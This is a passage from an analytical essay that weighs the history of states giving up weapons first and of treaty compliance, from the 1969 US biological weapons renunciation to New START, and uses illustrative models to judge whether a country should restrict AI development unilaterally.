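The Soviet government nevertheless insisted for another 16 months on banning chemical and biological weapons together, which the United States would not accept. In March 1971 the Soviet government dropped that condition and proposed a separate biological treaty. The two superpowers agreed on a text that year, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and toxins.

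The idea of a treaty predated the American decision, but the decision removed one of the main obstacles and probably brought the treaty forward by years. Tucker goes further and says that the decision led to the rapid negotiation of the convention.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much dangerous activity stopped. Wheeler told the council that the American programme was the only one in the non-communist world. If he was right, most of America's allies had no weapons to destroy when they signed. Many governments also shared the American doubts about the military value of germ weapons, so they might have accepted a ban regardless of who stopped first.

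Tucker argues that many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not made them less respectable by giving up its own. That is plausible, because a country that renounces a weapon can criticise others for seeking it, and because under the treaty governments had to hide any programme they ran. But nobody can observe how many programmes the American example prevented, and Iraq and South Africa both ran secret programmes after signing the treaty in 1972.

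The treaty was also easy to sign because it had no system of inspection. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Philip Farley, who represented the American arms control agency at the meeting in November 1969, had warned that an inspection scheme would be difficult to devise. One difficulty is that laboratories and fermenters that make vaccines can also grow germs for weapons.

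Stopping first may even have made the United States less insistent on inspections. It had already decided to give up biological weapons whatever others did, so it could gain from any Soviet promise without giving up anything more. A government still deciding whether to disarm would have had more to bargain with and more reason to insist on proof.

### The programme the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet programme began in 1928, long before the American one. In February 1969, nine months before Nixon's announcement, American intelligence reported recent evidence that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. Analysts could find no other satisfactory explanation for Soviet research on spreading botulinum toxin through the air, but they did not know which agents the Soviet Union had or in what quantities.

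Around 1973, about a year after signing the treaty, the Soviet government set up an organisation later known as Biopreparat. It presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines while using new genetic methods to develop weapons. By some estimates, the whole programme, including military laboratories, employed as many as 60,000 people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

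Plague and smallpox spread from person to person, unlike anything in the arsenal that Nixon destroyed. The danger of a worldwide epidemic came mainly from the Soviet programme, which continued after the renunciation. The renunciation could reduce that danger only by changing what the Soviet Union and other countries did.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a nearby military laboratory and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980, but could not prove it. Meselson himself found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s.

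After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that investigated in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in 1994, reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that animals had died in villages further along the same line. That line matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979. The team thought the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

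Western governments learned the true size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the treaty opened for signature. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Russia declared that an offensive programme had continued until March of that year. Nixon's assurance that intelligence would protect the country from surprise had therefore been too optimistic.

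### Did the American decision encourage Moscow?

Regis calls the renunciation naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and others kept building weapons in violation of the treaty. Tucker finds this too harsh. The question is whether the Soviet programme grew because the Americans stopped or would have grown anyway.

Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to get ahead in a field their rival had left. By signing a treaty without inspections, they could keep the Americans out and have the field to themselves. The timing of the Soviet expansion fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because scientists also learned to transfer genes between organisms in the early 1970s. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential Soviet biologist, argued that his country had fallen behind in these new methods and that they could produce better weapons. That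 argument would have appealed to the Soviet military even if Nixon had kept his arsenal.

Alibek, by contrast, recalls that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. He changed his mind only after he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. If Soviet leaders thought the same, the renunciation failed to reassure them, and it can't have tempted them with the prospect of a monopoly.

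American intelligence may have made this worse. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States still had a secret biological programme. Such deceptions were meant to make the Soviet Union waste money on fruitless research. If Garthoff is right, the FBI was undermining the example that the renunciation was meant to set.

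The effect of the deception is harder to judge. Soviet distrust predated the operation, and the American estimate of February 1969 had already cited documents showing that the Soviets expected the West to use germs in a war. A large military bureaucracy also had an incentive to believe in an enemy programme, because that belief justified its budget. The false reports may have helped those who wanted to expand the Soviet programme, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause of its expansion.

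The Americans also gave honest observers some reason to doubt them. The council's staff had recognised that a policy of purely defensive research would be credible only if the government settled questions such as how open Fort Detrick would be. Nixon suggested moving some programmes to the health department, which he said would still provide all the necessary information and would relax the scientists. A suspicious Soviet official could have seen this as a way to hide weapons research.

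The renunciation probably didn't cause the Soviet programme, though it may have affected its size. There is stronger evidence that the renunciation failed to restrain the Soviets than that it provoked them.

### The case in the break-even rule

The United States gave up little at home by renouncing biological weapons in 1969, and it lost almost no advantage over its rivals. It may even have gained one, if discouraging the spread of cheap weapons was worth more to it than keeping them. Under the break-even rule, a measure that sacrifices almost nothing is worthwhile even if it removes only a little of the risk and no other country follows.

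In the running example, suppose that if a country stops first, there is a 90% chance that the other important parties will sign a treaty, but only a 20% chance that its main rival will comply with it if they do. The chance that everyone ends up restrained is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. The table compares this with the country's calculation if it mistook signatures for compliance. All the values are illustrative, and none is an estimate for biological weapons.

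| Costs to the country that stops first | Nobody follows | 18% chance that all comply | Signatures taken for compliance (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic cost 1, competitive cost 1 | 20% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Domestic cost 1, no competitive cost | 10% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| Domestic cost 0.1, no competitive cost | 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With the costs in the top row, the mistake makes the required probability look less than a quarter of its true value. A country that believed the risk was 5% would stop when it should not. In the bottom row, the mistake would hardly ever change the decision. That row is the closest to the American position in 1969, so being wrong about Moscow was unlikely to lead the United States to the wrong decision.

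In the table, a rival who cheats is assumed to carry on roughly as before, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union each did 40% of the dangerous work and other countries would have done the remaining 20%. If everyone except the Soviet Union stopped and its programme doubled, the total would fall by only 20%. If its programme grew to two and a half times its size, the total would not fall at all. But growth that would have happened anyway does not count against the renunciation, so the dispute about Soviet motives matters.

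Nuclear deterrence limited what the United States could lose from Soviet cheating, because it made a deliberate attack dangerous for the attacker. But it could not prevent accidents like the leak at Sverdlovsk, and a contagious agent released in the same way could have spread far beyond the Soviet Union.

### What another case would need to have in common

The 1969 renunciation supports stopping first in other cases only if the leader would give up little by stopping. The leader must have another way to protect itself, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. The United States refused to give up chemical weapons, which suggests that it would not have stopped alone if it had thought biological weapons important. The sacrifice must also stay small as technology changes. American officials judged the value of biological weapons by the technology of the 1960s, and within a few years genetic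 engineering had made more effective ones conceivable.

The leader must also have a reason to stop that does not depend on others following. The United States stood to benefit if poorer countries lost interest in biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. The 1969 case offers little encouragement where the leader gains only if its main rival stops too, because Nixon also hoped the Soviet Union would stop, and it did not.

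For the example to reduce the danger elsewhere, the countries that follow it must have programmes to stop, and others must be able to see that they have stopped them. Compliance by one country with a large programme reduces the danger more than a hundred signatures from countries without programmes. If a single secret programme can cause the whole catastrophe, every country capable of running one has to follow the example.

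Finally, rivals have to believe that the leader has stopped, and the leader may have to give up the means of starting again to convince them. Wheeler told the council that the Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas could begin producing biological weapons within 30 days if the government kept it ready, but that restarting would take two to three years if the government closed it. Keeping the plant ready would have protected the United States against Soviet cheating, but it would also have given Moscow good reason to think the Americans had not stopped.

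## What happened when other states stopped first?

In five other cases between 1958 and 2022, a state gave up a weapon or a kind of test first. In three of them, the main rival soon did the same, but each time that rival already had its own reasons to stop.

### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1963

The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958. They promised to pause for a year, on conditions that included no detectable Soviet explosions, *Time* reported. The promise required little sacrifice at first, because the Americans had just rushed through a last series of tests in Nevada and weapons development could continue. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had begun his own halt that year, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. By October he was threatening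 to continue testing, but the Soviet Union soon stopped too.

None of the three was obliged to keep its halt on testing. As the American promise ran out at the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). None of the three tested for another 20 months. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to end the halt so that the United States could test small battlefield weapons.

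The Soviet Union resumed testing first. It announced its decision in August 1961 and carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A series of that size takes a long time to prepare, so the Soviet Union had probably been preparing while it still observed the halt. The United States resumed underground tests in September but did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962.

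Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963. In a speech at American University in Washington, he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

This quick success is weaker evidence for going first than it seems, because bargaining was already under way. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy in December 1962 that the time had come to end nuclear tests, according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). In the speech, Kennedy (1963) announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had agreed to hold talks in Moscow. Khrushchev later told an American diplomat that it was the greatest speech by any president since Roosevelt, the Council on Foreign Relations recounts. The speech may have eased the talks,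 but Khrushchev already thought a ban was worth discussing.

Both sides also gave up less under the treaty than they would have under a full ban, because they could continue testing underground. Excluding underground tests removed the dispute over inspections that had held up earlier talks.

### Gorbachev's 19 months

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, but President Ronald Reagan never reciprocated, and the United States carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted. In December 1986, the Soviet government complained of 24 American tests and warned that it could not show restraint "indefinitely", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Gorbachev ended the halt in February 1987.

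Reagan objected mainly that the halt would not affect both sides equally. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had almost finished modernising its own. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had completed their tests and that a joint halt would prevent the Americans from catching up. Some of his officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct Reagan's planned missile defences in space.

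They distrusted the offer, too. Many remembered 1961 and wanted no halt without verification. Gorbachev had also told Reagan about his decision only a day before announcing it, which made it look like propaganda. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined, and Time reported that the administration began to listen. But Reagan concluded that month that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. So better verification or a more tactful announcement probably would not have persuaded him to join.

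The halt did have some effect. Reagan responded by inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and in 1988 the two countries ran a joint verification experiment. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's persistence helped revive the subject.

Gorbachev began another one-year halt to nuclear testing in October 1991. This one prompted members of both parties in Congress to propose an American halt, which became law in October 1992 and has lasted ever since. By then the Cold War was over, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and seven years had passed since the first Soviet halt in 1985. A rival that takes that long to follow would be too late if the danger were only two or three years away.

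### The withdrawals of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range land-based nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use in battle) from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He intended to do this whether or not the Soviet Union responded.

Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and took 503 long-range missiles off alert. Bush announced further steps on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, announced his own the next day. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018).

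Bush acted five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, which had made him worry about who controlled the Soviet weapons. He also wanted to save money, and the weapons he gave up had lost much of their purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, conventional explosives could by then do almost everything short-range nuclear weapons had been designed for. Parts of the US Navy already wanted to get rid of theirs.

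The Soviet Union had even stronger reasons to save money. One of its officials estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. Gorbachev had also been urging many of the same measures for years. The National Security Archive (2016) describes Bush's initiatives as taking up earlier Soviet proposals, so it is hard to say who was following whom.

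The pledges were not legally binding and neither side could verify them, as Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. The United States also implicitly kept the right to put the weapons back on its ships in a crisis.

### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles that fly directly from the ground to hit a satellite. Such tests leave debris that endangers everyone's satellites. China's 2007 test produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

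Canada joined within a month, and five more countries followed by November. The total, including the United States, had reached 37 by October 2023, according to the foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). It had risen only to 38 in the latest available count, from about 2025.

Only four countries have ever destroyed satellites in this way: the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The last three have not joined the US pledge, so none of the countries that followed the United States has ever carried out such a test. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2022 to encourage such pledges, 155 countries voted in favour, but China and Russia voted against and India abstained, SpaceNews reported.

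The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had not said since the Cold War that it intended to deploy a weapon of this kind, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that it could still test one without destroying a satellite. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary said that the country had weapons in orbit, according to Arab News' *Pakistan calls for legally binding treaty to prevent arms race*. The pledge does not cover those weapons, but they give rivals another reason to doubt that the United States intends to show restraint in space.

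In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the nuclear policy expert Tong Zhao suggests that Russia and China now oppose even sensible measures when the United States proposes them. He recommends that the United States let countries outside the main rivalry take the lead.

### Osgood's theory of small steps

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a state to escape an arms race through unilateral steps, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. The state begins with a small concession that does not endanger its security. It announces the concession beforehand as part of a deliberate policy, invites its rival to reciprocate in some form, and then carries it out. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If not, the state keeps taking small steps for a considerable time, because a suspicious rival may dismiss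 a single gesture as a trick.

In the running example, a country can justify a small first step at a lower probability of catastrophe than it would need for the whole restriction. Suppose it first adopts a tenth of the restriction, with a tenth of the cost and effect, and goes further only if the others follow. With a 10% chance of being followed, the first step requires a 4.7% probability of catastrophe, compared with 13.6% for adopting the whole restriction at once. If the small step were only a fifth as persuasive, the required probability would be 10.9%, which is still lower because the country loses little when nobody follows, though it also gains very little protection then.

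Later research gives the theory partial support. Scholars have found elements of it in the conduct of both Kennedy and Bush. Gorbachev's test halt is a harder case because he persisted even though the United States did not reciprocate. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found in 1990 that his persistence improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public and US allies, but among only a few of Reagan's officials. Alan Collins concluded in 1998 that it began to reduce Western distrust. Gorbachev was changing much else in Soviet policy during those years, so the effect of the halt is difficult to isolate.

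The success of 1991 does not fit the theory especially well, because Bush announced sweeping cuts all at once, after relations had improved. Bidgood and Revill infer that a fair amount of trust must exist before a rival will interpret such a step correctly, which is a serious problem for a method meant to create trust where there is little.

### What the answered steps had in common

| First step | Cost to the first mover | What the main rival wanted | Main rival's response |
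|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain stop nuclear tests, October 1958 | Low at first | It had initiated its own halt that year | Stopped, then resumed in 1961 |
| Kennedy stops atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Low, since underground tests continued | An end to nuclear tests | Signed a treaty in August |
| Gorbachev stops nuclear tests, August 1985 | 19 months without tests | To test new weapons | Continued testing |
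| Bush withdraws short-range weapons, September 1991 | Low, with some savings | Many of the same cuts | Similar cuts within eight days |
| United States gives up destructive anti-satellite tests, April 2022 | Low | Neither Russia nor China supported the pledge | Neither joined |

A rival's own wishes are a better guide to whether it will follow than how little the first state gave up or how easily others could check. A first step helped rivals that already wanted to stop, but neither a long halt nor a widely supported pledge changed the mind of a rival that wanted to continue. States gave up little in all three steps that rivals matched, but also in the anti-satellite pledge, which the main rivals rejected. The rival matched the 1991 withdrawals even though they were much harder to check than the pledge. Other countries can detect a cloud of debris in orbit, just as they can detect a nuclear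 explosion in the atmosphere.

Bidgood and Revill add that a rival is more likely to respond if both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their weapons. They also advise states to choose steps that require enough sacrifice to prove they are sincere. But governments seem to go first mainly when they have little to lose, and their rivals know it. The first mover did not clearly give up anything it considered vital in any of the five cases, so they provide little evidence of how a rival would respond to a real sacrifice. OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, but Anthropic's step also required little sacrifice.

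### How likely is it that others will follow?

The main rival responded in three of the five cases (60%), but five cases are too few to reliably estimate a first step's chance of success. Even if they had been drawn at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The count also depends on the date chosen, because the 1958 halt looked like a success in 1960 and a failure in 1961.

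These famous episodes are not a random sample. People remember steps that led to a treaty or involved a leader like Gorbachev, and nobody has a complete list of offers that rivals ignored. A less famous example is Russia's 2019 promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did so first. Washington showed no interest in discussing it until early 2022, and Russia withdrew the promise in August 2025. A sample that omits many such failures makes success look too common. It may also omit quiet successes, such as India and Pakistan both refraining from nuclear tests since 1998 without a treaty that requires it.

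When a restriction is costly and the rival has shown little wish to stop, a 5% to 25% chance that the rival will follow seems a cautious assumption. This range is a judgement informed by the cases, not calculated from them. It lowers the threshold for acting alone from 20% to between 16.3% and 8.75%.

Even those figures may be too favourable, because a rival that follows might have agreed to stop anyway. Let *m* be the chance that waiting and negotiating would have produced the same joint restriction, and *n* the chance of being followed after going first. Going first is then better than waiting if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

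*p\* = (2 − n − m) / (100 × [0.1 + 0.4 × n − 0.5 × m])*

The last column of the table assumes that *m* is half of *n*.

| Chance of being followed | Required probability if waiting would achieve nothing | Required probability if waiting has half the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 16.3% | 17.9% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 16.1% |
| 15% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| 25% | 8.75% | 11.8% |
| 60% (the raw count) | 4.1% | 5.8% |

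A government that puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% would need a 50% chance of being followed to justify going first, even if waiting would achieve nothing. These cases can't support an estimate that high for a costly step.

A rival that already wants to stop is more likely to follow a state that stops first, but it is also more likely to agree without that first step. If its chance of following were 60% and its chance of agreeing anyway were 50%, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify going first would be 10%, not 4.1%. Similarly, Kennedy's 1963 announcement deserves credit only for making the treaty more likely or quicker than the talks alone would have.

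## How often do states keep arms control and technology treaties?

The defection odds of 0.3 and 0.6 in the running example were assumptions. Earlier treaties are the natural source of better figures, but their compliance rates range from 33% to more than 99%, depending on what one counts.

### What a compliance rate counts

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow followed the members up to 2010 and found that nine had a weapons programme while they belonged to the treaty. Of these, only North Korea went on to build a bomb, after withdrawing in 2003. Members also had to accept international inspections within 18 months of joining, and many were years late.

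| What one counts | Share that kept the treaty |
|---|---|
| Members that did not acquire nuclear weapons | More than 99% |
| Members that had no weapons programme | About 95% |
| Members with an inspection agreement in force in 2010 | 87% |
| Members with an inspection agreement in force in 1995 | 55% |

The top two figures assume 187 members, the number near the end of the period. The violation rate looks even lower when counted by year. Kaplow's data cover 5,662 country-years (a country-year is one country in the treaty for one year), so nine violators amount to about 0.16% a year.

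These rates are high partly because most members never wanted nuclear weapons. Apart from the five recognised powers, 16 countries have had nuclear weapons programmes since 1968, and nine of them were members at some point while their programmes ran. The United States and China both want advanced AI, so they are more like those 16 countries than like most members.

Many arms control treaties allow a state to leave after giving notice, so a state that leaves and then builds the weapon has not violated the treaty. For an AI restriction, such a withdrawal would do almost as much damage as cheating, although the other states would have a warning. Estimates of the odds of defection should therefore include withdrawals.

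The compliance rate also depends on which states are counted. At the end of 2024 the Biological Weapons Convention had 186 members. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) lists two of them, Russia and North Korea, as violators, so almost 99% of members were not found in violation. It also records "compliance concerns" about China and Iran, which means that American officials suspect a breach but are unsure of the facts or the law. Of the three members that matter most to a military balance, the United States, Russia and China, only the United States had neither a violation nor a concern recorded against it. That is a rate of 33%, and it relies on the U.S. government's assessment of its own compliance.

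### Half of the agreements succeeded, but which half?

Few datasets cover arms control as a whole. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University, and sorts them by how much oversight each provides. The strictest agreements allow an independent body to check what states do, while under others states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

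States concluded 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Wan and colleagues think such agreements need a rare political moment, when rivals trust each other somewhat but would still lose a great deal if the other side cheated unnoticed.

This study, done at a two-day research event, measures oversight rather than compliance. States may keep an agreement that nobody checks, but if nobody collects information on compliance, there is no reliable record of how often they comply.

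In *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) studied 37 agreements since 1918 that limited conventional forces in Europe and judged about half of them successful. His table lists 18 successes, 10 failures, 4 mixed results and 5 agreements that political change made irrelevant. Twelve were still in force.

An agreement can succeed in this sense, by preventing another war, even if one side complies with only part of it. Lippert counts the 2008 peace plan for Georgia as a success, although Georgia and the European Union accuse Russia of never withdrawing its troops as the plan required.

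Most of the successes concern islands, straits, buffer zones or defeated countries. Six of the 37 agreements are more like a bargain over AI, because rival great powers limited their own arsenals. Lippert scores none of them as a clear success. Three had mixed results: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The two London naval treaties and the Anglo-German naval agreement of the 1930s failed. Mixed results can still be worth having, since the INF Treaty led both superpowers to destroy a whole class of missiles.

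According to Lippert's appendix, states signed 29 of the 37 agreements in periods of optimism about international relations, which made up only about a third of the years since 1918. The record therefore contains little evidence of how well rivals keep agreements they make while relations are bad.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, is hard to classify. It came into force in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

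For most of that time, the two sides carried out New START. But in May 2021 Russia accused the United States of exceeding the limit on launchers and bombers by 101, according to the Russian news report *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III* from RBC. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors. The United States declared this a violation in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. The United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspections, calling both steps lawful countermeasures.

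Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports that Russia claimed it was still respecting the warhead limit, but the United States could not properly check this without inspections and data. New START could therefore count as a treaty that worked for about 12 of its 15 years, a treaty that Russia broke, or a limit that may have held to the end.

Neither side was bound after the treaty expired. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Trump administration refused to keep observing the limits because they did not cover China and, in its view, failed to restrain Russia. Russia offered to keep its forces steady if the United States did the same. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff reported in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that an American official said he knew of no informal agreement to do so. On 1 December the Arms Control Association reported that China, Russia and the United States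 were to discuss reducing nuclear risks, a much more modest aim than a new limit.

Letting a treaty expire doesn't violate it, so a count of violations leaves out expirations. But if an AI restriction with a fixed term isn't renewed, all parties could be released from it at once, possibly just as the most dangerous systems become possible to build.

### The American record of Moscow's conduct

The American government has published findings on treaty compliance since 1984, the longest such series. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews its findings on the Soviet Union and Russia. Ford was a senior American arms control official at the time, so this is one party's account of its rival.

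On this account, Moscow's compliance rose and fell with its relations with Washington. In 1985 the United States alleged nine cases of Soviet violations. As the Cold War ended, the Soviet foreign minister admitted that a radar station at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the treaty on missile defences, and by 1991 the Soviets had begun to dismantle the station. Relations worsened again in the 2000s, and Russia secretly developed a cruise missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. The United States left that treaty in 2019.

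Yet Ford also reports that up to 2020 Russia consistently kept START, the 2002 Moscow Treaty and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. It kept New START while breaking the INF Treaty, so a general tendency to cheat cannot explain its behaviour. Russia had openly wanted to end or change the INF Treaty since at least 2004, but the limits on long-range weapons apparently still suited it.

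Some of the American findings are beyond reasonable dispute because Moscow later admitted the violation at Krasnoyarsk and, as the 1969 case showed, a secret biological weapons programme. But Russia denied breaking the INF Treaty. The findings rest partly on unpublished intelligence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one edition of the report for offering little evidence.

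The United States found that it had met all its arms control obligations in 2024. But it did not finish destroying its declared chemical weapons until July 2023, more than 11 years after the final extended deadline. Russia also missed its deadline, though by less. A count based only on American findings would probably understate American breaches and might overstate Russian ones.

### A ban on a chemical

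The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a closer match for AI restrictions in one respect, because it restricts a commercially useful technology. Its members, now nearly every country, agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One of these is CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Production for such uses was supposed to stop everywhere by 2010.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and in 2021 Montzka's team reported that annual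 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise.

The treaty survived this breach, and the damage to the ozone layer was probably small. This outcome is more encouraging than the running example, which assumes that one defection leaves a country in the same position as if it had restricted AI alone. If the parties to an AI agreement discovered and repaired half of all breaches before those breaches did harm, a 26% chance of defection would in effect fall to 13%, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the restriction would fall from 3.2% to 2.5%.

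Compliance with the ban on CFC-11 was unusually easy to restore. Manufacturers had substitutes, so a company that cheated only saved some money, and a government gained almost nothing by protecting it. The gas also drifted abroad, where monitoring stations detected it. Even so, the first report of rising emissions was published about six years after the rise began. A secretly trained AI system could do irreversible harm in much less time, and it would be far more valuable to a state than illegal CFC-11 production was.

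The available evidence suggests that companies were evading Chinese law rather than acting on a government decision. An AI agreement would likewise depend on how well each government controls its own developers.

### Promises that cost nothing

The legal scholar Louis Henkin observed that almost all nations keep almost all their international obligations almost all of the time. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this may mean little, because states tend to sign treaties that require only small changes from what they would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties doesn't show whether states would comply with one that required a real sacrifice.

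Suppose that 100 states sign a ban on a weapon, and 90 of them never wanted it. If half of the other ten cheat, compliance is 95% overall but only 50% among the states that wanted the weapon. Adding ten more uninterested members would raise overall compliance to 95.5% without changing the danger.

States that expect to break a treaty can also stay out of it. The convention against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Wan and colleagues note that Russia and Ukraine have openly used these weapons but don't count as violators because neither signed the convention.

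To find out whether a treaty changes behaviour, researchers have to compare its members with similar states outside it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu attempted this for the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They adjusted statistically for differences between states inclined to join and other states, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such methods can't capture every difference between the two groups, but the result is evidence that the treaty restrained some states that would otherwise have pursued these weapons.

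A broader review was much less favourable. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (*PNAS*, 2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make other treaties more effective.

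These findings are compatible because the review by Hoffman and colleagues averaged over many kinds of treaty, including human rights treaties, where a government gains little by punishing another for mistreating its own citizens. Arms control is different, as Kaplow points out, because each state benefits directly when its rivals comply. An AI restriction would share that advantage. But the review is still a reason not to assume that a signed agreement will work, especially if nobody can enforce it.

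### Breaches that nobody saw

Compliance records also leave out violations nobody has discovered. Russia probably began developing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty by the mid-2000s, and flight-tested it from 2008. The United States first raised the missile with Moscow in 2013 and announced a violation in 2014. In its annual reports from 2010 to 2013, it declared that no new issues had arisen under the treaty. Anyone who calculated a compliance rate from those reports would have counted Russia as compliant.

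Biological weapons are even harder to detect. The US State Department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if that is right, it was in breach for several years, but the department first reported concerns in 1993. The department is still unsure whether China ever destroyed what it had made.

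Small nuclear tests raise the same problem. The department says Russia has carried out some since 1996, despite a declared halt to testing. In February 2026 American officials accused China too. If the accusations are right, states thought to be observing the halt have broken it repeatedly. Even if they are wrong, suspicion that nobody can resolve is weakening the halt.

Poor detection can make measured breach rates much too low. If observers discover only half of all breaches, a measured rate of 3% a year means a true rate of 6%. A treaty without inspections may therefore have fewer recorded breaches than one with them because its violators are harder to catch.

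### When compliance depends on trust

Kaplow is mainly interested in what states learn from such records. He assumes each state has its own threshold, the level of compliance it must expect from the others before it will comply itself. States that feel threatened, or could easily build the weapon, have high thresholds. When the United Nations asked governments in 1962 on what conditions they would give up nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied wanted their neighbours to do the same.

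In the running example, a country that puts the probability of catastrophe at 8% does better by stopping if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to stop. A country that puts it at 6% needs to be at least 78% sure, so it would start to cheat too if news of cheating elsewhere lowered its confidence from 80% to 70%.

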